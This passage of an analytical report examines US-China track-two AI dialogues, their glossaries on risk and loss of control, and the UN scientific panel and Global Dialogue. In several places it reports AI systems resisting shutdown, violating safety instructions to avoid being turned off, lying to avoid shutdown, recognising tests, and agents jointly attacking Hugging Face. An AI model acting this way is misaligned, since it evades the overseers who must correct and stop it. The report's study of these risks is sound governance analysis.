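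Both teams affirmed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight or control. Governments could accept those points while conceding little, since the laws of war already applied and "appropriate" was open to interpretation. By April 2024 the teams had agreed on the more specific principle that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, as recorded in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed that principle in November.

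*Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) describes the working method from the Chinese side. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, has taken part from the start. The two institutions choose the topics and participants together, meet in third countries, invite official observers and send summary reports to their governments. Since armies had published few real cases of AI in combat, the teams wrote fictional ones, including some about autonomous weapons in space and the deep ocean, and one about a large language model that advises a commander in battle.

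The American side has included Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese member, studies cybersecurity, and Li Qiang, a military lawyer, belongs to the Chinese working group on terminology. Few members build frontier models, the shortage that Xu and Sun complained of. Meserole has since moved to the Frontier Model Forum, which gives the dialogue one link to the Western developers.

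### Surviving the bad years

According to Xiao and Zhu, the teams held two rounds a year even when relations were at their worst. The numbering of the rounds nearly matches this, since the third was in October 2020 and the ninth in February 2024, which leaves five for the three calendar years in between. Official talks were suspended during that period, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds by June 2026.

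Secrecy probably helped, because nobody had to defend a meeting that the public didn't know about. Meeting abroad or online avoided the question of who should visit whom. The same experts also kept returning. Even so, Xiao told the 2025 discussion that tension between the two countries had limited the participants' progress, although they had achieved their original aims of communication and understanding.

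In July 2026, Hass said that some unofficial meetings seem to achieve nothing, and then "step increases" in productivity follow. He thought observers should judge the official talks in the same way. He called the first of these, the Biden administration's only official meeting with China on AI, "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

The record of the dialogue fits his description. After the essays of 2020, its best-known products appeared between 2024 and 2026. But organisers can always describe an unproductive period as preparation for the next jump, and a funder cannot tell at the time whether they are right. The jumps may also depend on politics. The first glossary appeared nine months after Biden and Xi endorsed official talks on AI, when cooperation had become easier to admit to.

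### Two glossaries

The participants found early on that they were using the same words to mean different things. A terminology group was working by September 2023, and at the ninth round the teams compared their first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems". Brookings published the American half, *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, on 30 August 2024, and CISS published a Chinese counterpart, *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms*, the same year.

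Brookings explained that the teams were comparing definitions and had not tried to write common ones, so it is misleading to call the result a shared glossary, as people often do. In the same month, Xiao and Zhu claimed "consensus on 25 terms", but the consensus may have been about which terms to define. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow in the terminology group, defended the comparison in remarks quoted by China Daily, saying it showed where the two sides perceived risk differently and why.

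At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the teams turned from weapons to risks. They proposed 20 terms, and each team defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American experts defined an existential risk as one that would permanently harm at least a fifth of the world's population, or make at least half of global infrastructure or the livable environment immediately unusable. Most people could survive such an event. The IDAIS scientists who wrote about threats to humanity's existence meant something worse, so even two Americans could misunderstand each other's use of the term.

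"Loss of control" came last, in January 2026. The American experts define it as humans being unable to direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) covers only this term. Li Qiang, who wrote it, found no established definition in Chinese literature on AI. His own definition includes systems that fail to operate according to human objectives, as well as those that people cannot effectively oversee or interrupt.

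Li also includes loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. If an extremist persuaded a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, the American experts would call this misuse, because the company could still switch the chatbot off. Under the Chinese entry, it could count as loss of control. A Chinese delegate who says Beijing wants to discuss loss of control may therefore be thinking of terrorists, while an American delegate thinks of a model that resists shutdown.

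Li also suggests applying to AI systems, by analogy, two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group's acts. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the acts in question. The choice of test would matter after an accident. If an autonomous agent attacked a foreign network without instructions, its operator might be held responsible under the first test but not the second.

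### The 2026 report on non-state actors

In January 2026 members of both delegations published a set of essays on criminals, terrorists and other private groups that misuse AI. The lead essay is by Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, who built on remarks by Kahl at a recent round. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, made three proposals:

- The two countries would agree on safety guidelines for deployed models, including limits on what a model will tell users about cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Otherwise malicious users could simply pick the less restrictive country's models, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage".
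- They would exchange information about people who have tried to misuse AI, such as examples of their prompts and patterns of behaviour.
- They would open emergency channels, formal and informal, to establish who was behind an attack before either government retaliated.

Mutual interest is clearest in the first proposal, because weak safeguards in one country endanger both, but this proposal may also be the hardest to carry out. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Chinese developers would have to spend time and money on stronger safeguards, and a later guideline could not change the copies of open-weight models already in circulation.

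Sharing information raises a different problem, because the other government learns how to get past a safeguard from a useful example of a dangerous prompt, and may learn what a company can detect from the pattern of attacks. Chan therefore suggests that sharing even limited information would help, and notes that the countries have cooperated to some degree on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.

The other authors broadly agree with Chan, but each finds his plan incomplete. Michael O'Hanlon, a defence scholar at Brookings, warns that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear arms control easier. He recommends screening people who want to use advanced equipment for making DNA. But he doubts that any of this will suffice while the great powers are deploying the technology against each other. He ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a formula for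 coexistence, one of the broadest proposals anyone in this dialogue has made.

Qi Haotian, from the Chinese team, explains how small agreements might grow. The countries could begin with parallel safety practices and limited exchanges between regulators, learn what works, and adjust before either had exposed much. He insists that the measures must not hold back legitimate development or widen the technological gap between rich and poor countries. For many Chinese participants, a safety rule that also preserves an American lead would fail this test.

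Zheng Lefeng objects that an agreement between only the United States and China would not be enough. Nuclear controls worked partly because the materials were scarce and states could guard them, whereas AI models are easy to copy and widely available. A terrorist refused by American and Chinese systems could use another one. Like Meserole, Zheng wants Washington and Beijing to agree first and then take their understandings to the United Nations, but he thinks a bilateral agreement won't solve the problem unless other countries adopt it.

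In May 2026, before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Chan repeated the idea of an emergency line in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* (Hass and Chan). The two governments agreed on the incident channel four months later.

### The meeting in Thailand

Another group of Americans and Chinese met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the time of the official talks in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* is based on interviews with two of the Americans before the meeting, so it covers what the Americans planned but not what the meeting achieved. The two were Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who did not want to be named.

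This series had taken up AI in about 2018. According to the former official, the Chinese participants first wanted to agree on broad principles, and the Americans used role-play to persuade them that principles weren't enough. In one exercise, a weapon belonging to one of two invented countries, Blue-Land and Green-Land, hits the other's plane and kills the pilot. The country that owns the weapon insists that the algorithm made a mistake, but nobody believes it because it cannot show any record of how it tested the weapon.

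The exercise showed that if a country wants others to accept that an accident was unintentional, it has to prepare the evidence years earlier, when it tests the system. The Americans therefore went to Thailand hoping to finish a set of proposed standards for testing military AI. These would include an investigation after a serious accident and some assurance that the owner would fix the fault before returning the weapon to service.

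In one conversation, a Chinese official suggested that a 75 per cent safety level would be enough. When the Americans protested, he asked whether that meant one dead American. The former official thought he might have been joking. The former official also assumed that every meeting included someone sent to collect intelligence, but he didn't mind, since a spy's report might get the message to Beijing faster. He and his colleagues briefed Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to brief them again afterwards.

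INHR, a non-governmental organisation, probably ran the series. It hosts a white paper on the same subject, which American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed that December after almost two years. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises its 22 recommendations. They include testing military AI under conditions close to real operations, retesting it when those conditions change, and identifying in advance the errors that could be catastrophic, especially in strategic command systems.

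The experts settled for less on accidents than the former official had wanted. They advised that governments "should consider" standards for investigating serious incidents and correcting their causes. The summary does not oblige a country to keep a faulty weapon out of service or share its findings. The testing advice is more specific than most of what the Brookings–Tsinghua teams have published, and an army could adopt much of it without consulting its rival.

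The Americans planned to discuss AI and chemical or biological weapons next. They worried that someone might combine a language model with a biological design tool, a specialised program that helps create new proteins or other biological constructs. This topic would bring the series closer to the extreme risks that concern IDAIS, though with a focus on terrorism.

### Talks held in or run from Geneva

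Geneva has professional mediators as well as diplomats. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, for example, arranges private talks between parties to armed conflicts. Another mediation organisation, the Shaikh Group, reportedly brought Western AI companies and Chinese experts together in 2023. Company staff, unlike former generals, may be able to change a safeguard themselves, but they have their own reasons to say little, because they must protect trade secrets and answer to shareholders.

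The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) has published a summary of one of its meetings, held in Vienna on 5 December 2025 with two institutes that specialise in nuclear non-proliferation. Non-governmental experts from China and the United States discussed AI and nuclear energy, the day after a symposium on the subject at the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026), the experts saw a chance to help other countries run power stations more safely, and both sides expected their countries to pursue dominance without lowering safety standards. The meeting was not about extreme risks from frontier AI, so it does not count as a dialogue on that subject.

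| Series or meeting | Participants | Secrecy | Output | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua | Former officials, security scholars, lawyers; official observers | Secret until December 2020; sessions still private, but some members speak publicly | Parallel glossaries, essays, reports to governments | Military AI; later also misuse and loss of control |
| Thailand series | Former officials and academics, with experts from third countries | Private; two Americans gave interviews, one anonymously | Probably the 22 testing practices of December 2024 | Testing of military AI |
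| GCSP in Vienna | Non-governmental experts | No names in the summary | Short chair's summary | AI and nuclear energy |

IDAIS publishes signed conclusions, whereas these groups publish little, and often do so late. Outsiders can judge the 22 testing practices on their merits, but they have to rely on the organisers' account of most of the rest, including the reports to governments.

### Loss of control and the narrow agenda

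Critics can object that such agreements leave out the danger that most worries the scientists, which is that an AI system escapes its developer's control without anyone intending it. For its first five years, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue dealt mainly with weapons that commanders might misuse or misunderstand, and the 2026 essays are about malicious people. Something like this kind of escape happened at Hugging Face six months after the essays appeared.

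The practitioners can reply that they do discuss loss of control. Xiao wrote in 2026 that track-two talks between the two countries covered it along with cyber and biological threats. The January glossary entries support her account, and in 2025 the American experts had already defined a related military term, an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", in which a technical failure sets off a chain reaction that governments cannot quickly stop. Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow, includes loss of control among the risks that the two countries could assess together. For the official dialogue, CISS has also recommended a taxonomy that lists malfunctions of advanced systems alongside misuse.

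Their second answer, implied by Qi's argument for small steps, is that governments should start with issues where neither side has to admit to anything, and build procedures they can later use for harder cases. An emergency line set up for terrorist attacks would work just as well for a runaway AI agent, and in the first hours of an attack nobody may know whether terrorists or an AI agent is responsible.

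That is true of the emergency line but not of Chan's other proposals. Files on malicious users do not help when no such user is involved, and limits on what a model tells people do not restrain an agent that acts on its own. The measures that would help, such as reports of dangerous behaviour during a developer's internal tests, require the kind of admission that the London declaration let governments avoid. The two countries have less mutual interest in these measures, because the first to disclose may put itself at a commercial or military disadvantage. The specialists have put loss of control on the agenda, but have not yet published a bilateral proposal designed for it.

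The Hugging Face attack also shows how much an emergency line would depend on domestic arrangements. OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents as the probable cause. If the target had been a Chinese company, an American official with a direct line to Beijing would have had nothing reliable to report during that week. Chan acknowledges that his proposals need new institutions inside each country. For loss of control, each country would have to require developers to find out quickly what their systems have done and to tell their government.

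## The case for a UN forum: the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The security specialists' proposals would cover two countries. The United Nations has 191 other members, and someone who uses AI to shut down hospitals or make a pathogen could harm people in any of them. Supporters of a UN forum conclude that all these states should have a say in the rules, and that governments need a common body of evidence before writing them.

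### Why every state would have a seat

Countries without an AI industry may be most at risk from misuse. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN Panel, judges in its first report that the global South is disproportionately vulnerable because it has fewer means to withstand an attack or limit the damage. It also finds that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Testers in California may never notice this weakness, which an attacker anywhere could exploit with translation software.

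The next argument is about legitimacy. The UN Panel, citing the UN's trade and development agency, reports that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Their governments have little reason to enforce rules they did not help write. Zheng Lefeng argued in the Brookings–Tsinghua essays that a limit agreed only in Washington and Beijing would not be enough without these governments' help. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) that the further AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have.

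Legitimacy is less useful for controlling how companies train new frontier models. According to the UN Panel, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15 per cent. If those two agreed to slow down, they would not need the consent of the other 191 UN member states. The case for a universal body is strongest for dealing with a dangerous model that already exists and has begun to spread.

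Yoshua Bengio, a founder of IDAIS, also co-chairs the UN Panel. At the launch of the Panel's report, according to the United Nations transcript, he said the facts should come first because mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth. If the facts aren't settled first, a government that dislikes a proposed limit might deny the danger rather than admit to a commercial motive. Few governments could detect this, because most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

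This argument faces a difficulty that the UN Panel calls the evidence dilemma. By the time the evidence is good enough to justify a rule, it may be too late for the rule to help. Guterres told governments "Do not wait" on the day they received a report labelled preliminary. His advice is consistent with the argument only if governments need shared evidence, rather than complete evidence, before they act.

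### How resolution 79/325 set up the two bodies

Guterres established the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), the body recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue in September 2024, and member states promised both that month in the Global Digital Compact. The UN General Assembly set out the details in Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, so the record does not show how strongly each state supported it.

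Under the resolution, the UN Panel assesses the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI by synthesising existing research, and the Global Dialogue discusses how to respond. The Panel publishes one summary report a year, which it presents at the Global Dialogue, and adds thematic briefs when it sees fit. Its co-chairs also update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

Governments can comment at those updates, but the resolution gives them no right to approve the text. Governments in the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Bengio said people who had watched the wrangling over that summary advised a clean separation between science and policy. An Agence France-Presse journalist objected at the launch that the IPCC had explained the science for decades and it hadn't worked. Bengio replied that the Global Dialogue has the political mandate, and scientists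 can still campaign outside the UN, as he and many colleagues do.

Guterres chose the members through an open call with published criteria. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026), and he recommended 40. He had to consider expertise, geography, gender and nominations from governments. No more than two members could share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees could not serve. He therefore could not choose people solely for their knowledge of frontier AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 for three years by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

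Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, thinks the effort depends on that kind of balance. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that governments need assessments that take account of politics, but scientists need to be free of political influence. He argues that institutions that fail to balance the two lose authority and decline.

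Panel members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and to keep doing so if appointed. However, it does not bar people who have conflicts or require the UN to publish the disclosures. It is stricter about donations, which it calls for to be made public.

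The UN Panel lists the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its donors. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The allegation comes from one news outlet and does not show that any finding was altered, but published disclosures would let outsiders check for themselves.

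The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, headed by Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat. United Nations University staff help with drafting and answer to the UN Panel on substance. Because the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to provide this support within existing resources, the work also depends on voluntary contributions.

The UN Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy or study AI for military purposes, and it has no power to inspect laboratories or demand companies' test results. The military exclusion rules out the subject that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began with. It also complicates work on biological weapons, because the Panel interprets the exclusion as covering chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military domain. Neither the Panel nor the Global Dialogue is guaranteed to last, and the General Assembly may decide whether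 to continue them at its session that opens in September 2027.

### The members

The resolution required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio is Canadian, and his co-chair, Maria Ressa, is a journalist from the Philippines who has won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries. China, the United States and Germany have two each, although the United States has three-quarters of the computing power. The Chinese members are Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, who now directs the ZJ Lab, and Haitao Song, president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute. The American members are the computer scientists Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer.

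People who understand AI well have often worked in the industry, so disclosure matters. The report praises Alibaba's Qwen models for their part in the growth of open-source AI, and readers should know about Wang's connection to the company, though this is not evidence of bias.

A text by Chinese, American and Russian scientists is harder for a government to dismiss as a rival's propaganda. Ressa said the lack of policy advice made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". But the UN Panel claims only a broad consensus and does not expect every member to endorse every point, so readers can't tell whether Song or Palmer agrees with a particular sentence about loss of control.

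### What the preliminary report finds

The UN Panel held its first meeting in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa said the members wrote it in about a month and a half, using figures up to May. The findings have no formal confidence ratings, so readers have to judge their strength from the wording and the sources.

The UN Panel's firmest claims about loss of control are that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions. It also says, without qualification, that the risk of losing control grows significantly as systems get more freedom to act.

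The direct evidence for these claims is more limited. In the laboratory, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Such results show that systems can misbehave, but not how often they would in ordinary use or how much damage would follow. The report gives no probability of catastrophe.

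Some of the sources are also old. The UN Panel cites a 2015 paper, written long before the present AI agents existed, to support its statement that methods of control remain underdeveloped. It cites a 2024 survey on models that lie to avoid shutdown. The report warned that testing one agent at a time cannot reveal dangers that emerge when many agents interact. Much newer evidence of such dangers arrived within two weeks of publication, when OpenAI's agents began their joint attack on Hugging Face on 11 July.

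The UN Panel is more cautious about AI that helps build its successors. It notes that developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code, and that some forecasters expect this to speed up progress and make control harder. At the launch, Bengio described a runaway version of this process as one plausible scenario, and said he was agnostic about claims that it might be only 18 months to two years away.

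The report's evidence on misuse is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. It says that criminals have already used AI to assist attacks, and that a model found a flaw people had missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. With the help of such models, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. On a test in which agents reproduce known weaknesses in real software, the best success rate rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year.

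These examples come partly from Anthropic, which built the model, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Both were looking for flaws to fix. The figures therefore show what an attacker could do with such a model, but they don't measure how much harm attackers have done.

The UN Panel lists biological and chemical misuse among the evidence gaps. It accepts studies showing that AI reduces the expertise needed, but says the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic are poorly understood. This position is weaker than the IDAIS proposals, which would have governments screen DNA orders without waiting for that uncertainty to be resolved.

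The report states flatly that capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Its evidence on capabilities is good. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. According to one study, the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months.

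Evidence on safeguards is incomplete. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. The UN Panel concludes that assurance "largely depends on developer goodwill". It also counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and finds that people rarely measure whether these instruments work. The lack of measurement is a good reason to evaluate them, but it does not prove that they fail.

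The co-chairs gave stronger warnings than the report. In a United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The report says only that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Ressa explained that members from many backgrounds move towards the centre when they have to agree, so the text is "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Requiring agreement makes the remaining findings more credible, but it could also remove well-founded warnings that are still disputed.

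### What the report leaves out

The report proposes no red lines, thresholds or inspection body. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the UN Panel had not recommended an international organisation to examine models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's role, though such concerns had influenced what it chose to investigate.

Some passages come close to advice anyway. The UN Panel writes that action is needed on AI agents, and that rapid international action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom. It calls a UN-based platform for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". The Panel assumes that the UN is the foremost forum for cross-border risks of this scale, and offers little argument to readers who doubt that the UN should lead.

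Fudan University's mostly favourable commentary lists further questions for early study, including who is liable when an AI agent causes damage and how countries could verify what happened.

Future briefs may fill some gaps. The UN Panel names the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as possible subjects, followed by uses of AI in fields such as space, law and finance. The list does not include extreme risk, though the panel says it is not complete.

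### The first Global Dialogue

El Salvador's and Estonia's ambassadors to the UN, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired the first Global Dialogue at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The organisers had spent six months on consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Four UN offices and agencies, including the ITU and UNESCO, ran the joint secretariat.

The resolution allows up to two days a year for a plenary with government speeches, the UN Panel's presentation and thematic discussions. Governments, companies, universities and civil society groups could attend. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, individuals acting solely in a personal capacity could not attend. Members of a track-two group therefore had to attend through an accredited organisation, even though the UN Panel's members spoke there in a personal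 capacity.

The discussions covered four clusters:

- the opportunities and implications of AI;
- capacity-building and unequal access to AI;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including whether countries' approaches are compatible;
- human rights, transparency and human oversight.

Extreme risks take up a small share of the agenda, mainly in the third cluster. This reflects the resolution, which asks the Global Dialogue to help AI serve the Sustainable Development Goals and close digital divides.

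The programme left little time for the science. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists one hour for the UN Panel on the first morning, slightly less than for the opening ceremony, followed by a two-hour government segment. The afternoon clusters on opportunities and on unequal access met at the same time, so a delegation with one AI specialist had to choose between them.

Attendance was high, though the counts differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 4,200 participants from over 170 countries. Both country counts are far above the roughly 30 that usually take part in the AI safety summits' expert work. Aneja and Gupta (2026),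 in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, saw the meeting as a rare opportunity when other routes to international cooperation are shrinking.

The meeting produced a summary by its two co-chairs rather than a treaty or negotiated declaration, so they could describe what they had heard without asking 193 governments to accept each sentence. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The first is that AI offers great promise but has wide-ranging implications, and the second is that unequal infrastructure, computing power and skills determine which countries benefit. Few governments would dispute either point, so agreeing on them requires little compromise.

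Guterres was more specific, telling the meeting that his four priorities were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). The scientists' idea of red lines thus reached a UN platform with ministers present. But his speech did not commit any member state, and he did not need any state's agreement to give it.

The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, and the UN Panel's first full report is due that year. The resolution requires the meeting's co-chairs to hold consultations between governments on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. Those understandings will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the General Assembly may decide the future of the Panel and the Dialogue. If governments cannot agree on a sentence about loss of control,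 that will probably become clear during the consultations.

### Bengio's other report

Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, which began after Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and another edition in 2026. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), published by Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), describes the interim version as a synthesis of research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI.

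Its governance is simpler because Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for the text. Representatives of 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN advise him, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety*. Under its procedures, the report should acknowledge where experts disagree and why. One person can keep an important but disputed finding in the text and explain the dispute, whereas a group of 40 may have to soften it.

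| | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Bletchley Park summit, 2023 |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities and risks of advanced AI |
| Responsibility for the text | 40 members, by broad consensus | The chair, with contributing experts |
| Role of governments | The General Assembly appointed the experts by majority vote, and its members can comment | Nominees of 30 countries advise the chair |
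| Extreme risks | One subject among many | A central subject |

DSIT presented the interim report as the first time the international community had come together to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI. The UN calls its own report the first global, independent scientific assessment. That claim is reasonable if "global" means that every member state helped create the panel, but the panel was not the first international group to review the evidence.

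The two reports are not independent checks on each other. They share a chair, and the UN Panel cites the 2026 safety report on subjects including AI behaviour that diverges from human goals, the dependence of safety testing on developers, and the evidence dilemma. A diplomat should therefore not count a warning that appears in both as two separate discoveries. The UN Panel adds the judgement of a more diverse group of experts, appointed by the General Assembly, who examined some of the same evidence and broadly accepted it.

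### Can seven domains leave room for extreme risk?

The preliminary report covers seven domains, from AI science and the economy to culture and child safety. It discusses loss of control in one paragraph of a nine-point list about AI agents, and again in a section that also covers energy use and electronic waste. It does not give diplomats enough detail to know which early signs should trigger a shutdown, or what to ask a developer after an accident.

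The obvious objection is that the panel's mandate is too wide for it ever to go deep enough on the gravest dangers. Few of its 40 members can be specialists in any one of them, and its one main report a year must cover everything. The need for broad agreement makes this worse, because experts disagree most about extreme risks. Having more time to draft than in 2026 will help, but it won't narrow the mandate.

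In the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres told the panel's members that their mandate was "intentionally broad", from frontier systems to effects already visible in societies and economies. His reason was that AI will affect all three areas of the UN's work: peace and security, human rights, and development. The broad mandate also makes political sense, because many governments came to Geneva wanting computing power, skills and tools in their own languages. If the panel studied only catastrophe, they would have less reason to attend, and the UN would lose the universal participation that justifies its role.

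That reply explains why the annual report has to be broad, but not why none of the briefs the UN Panel has named covers extreme risk, since a brief can be narrow without driving anyone away. The resolution already lets the UN Panel form working groups and consult outside experts informally, and the panel has offered to take on new tasks from member states. It could therefore produce a brief on how AI agents escape control, with the Hugging Face attack as its main case.

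## How institutes brief diplomats and reach the UN Panel

The UN Panel may consult outside experts, and governments may comment on its work. But few diplomats can follow a technical argument about AI, and scientists rarely know which diplomat to contact. A handful of institutes, mostly in Geneva, New York and Oxford, try to bring the two groups together.

### Why diplomats need briefing

A small country's mission in Geneva may have only a few people to cover trade, health, refugees, human rights and disarmament. The diplomat assigned to AI is usually a generalist who also covers several other subjects and moves to another post after a few years, so the successor has to start again. According to *Trusted Spaces for Science, Technology and Diplomacy* (2025), a project of the UN University Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR), diplomats often have limited resources and no structured access to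 expertise. Scientists lack clear ways into the process, and their findings rarely arrive when a negotiator needs them.

Even the United States, with about 8,000 diplomats, has virtually none who work on frontier AI, according to the Simon Institute's *Diplomacy for US-China rapprochement on frontier AI*, a draft memo linked from a 2025 event page. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, offers to fill such gaps, so it has a reason to exaggerate them.

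The technology also changes between sessions. The second Global Dialogue is due ten months after the first. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. If that pace continues, systems will handle tasks roughly three to six times as long by the time delegates meet again.

Suppose a delegate receives a draft sentence about "loss of control". A briefer can explain what laboratory tests have and have not shown about it, and that American and Chinese experts define the term differently. If another country then tries to replace "loss of control" with "misuse", the delegate will notice and know that the change alters the meaning of the sentence.

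At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Yoshua Bengio said that scientists find it hard to write for policymakers and need feedback from people who are used to working between science and policy, according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026).

Briefers can give diplomats technical knowledge, but they can't give them legal authority or create political will in their governments. For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student project at Geneva's Graduate Institute, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts, who thought that governments were failing to prepare for AI risks because they lacked all three, as well as common interests.

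UNU-CPR, which is part of the UN, and the Geneva Science-Policy Interface hold invitation-only sessions for member states' representatives. In June 2026, a month before the Global Dialogue, they held one on AI systems that deceive and another on how to verify frontier models. IDAIS had discussed deception in Shanghai and verification in Venice, and the sessions let diplomats hear about both subjects without going to a track-two meeting. Universities are also entering the field. The AI Governance Initiative's new *Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab* studies how to support officials who conduct AI diplomacy.

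### The Simon Institute

Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer founded the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in 2021. They announced it on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. They had designed the institute's website for international policymakers, and used the forum to explain their plans to other effective altruists and possible funders.

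A year later, *Update on the Simon Institute* described a chance to "inculcate longtermism and existential risk reduction" in institutions that can claim to speak for all humanity. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-term future is one of the most important moral aims. The team thought it could use about $4 million more by 2025 and hoped effective altruists would provide most of its funding.

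The institute first worked on global catastrophes in general. It and the UN's disaster-reduction office wrote a report on hazards that can escalate. The institute also brought up the risks of advanced AI when governments reviewed the Sendai Framework, the UN's agreement on disasters. In 2023 it narrowed its work to AI.

The Simon Institute's largest documented grant came from Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving. Longterm Wiki's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* records $1,461,194 over two years from April 2024, or about $730,000 a year. The money was for general support, so the institute could decide how to spend it. The memo describes the staff who worked on the UN Panel as "just a handful of dedicated people", without giving a number.

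Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* is the source for most of what is known about the training. The Simon Institute has run a three-part series for missions in Geneva and courses in English and French for missions in New York. In some sessions, diplomats watch demonstrations of what AI can do. Others cover subjects such as compute governance, controlling AI through the chips and data centres it needs. The institute has also held workshops for negotiators working on the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, and it advises individual officials privately.

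The profile reads like the institute's description of itself. It has no attendance figures or comments from diplomats, so it does not show how many people took the courses or what they learned.

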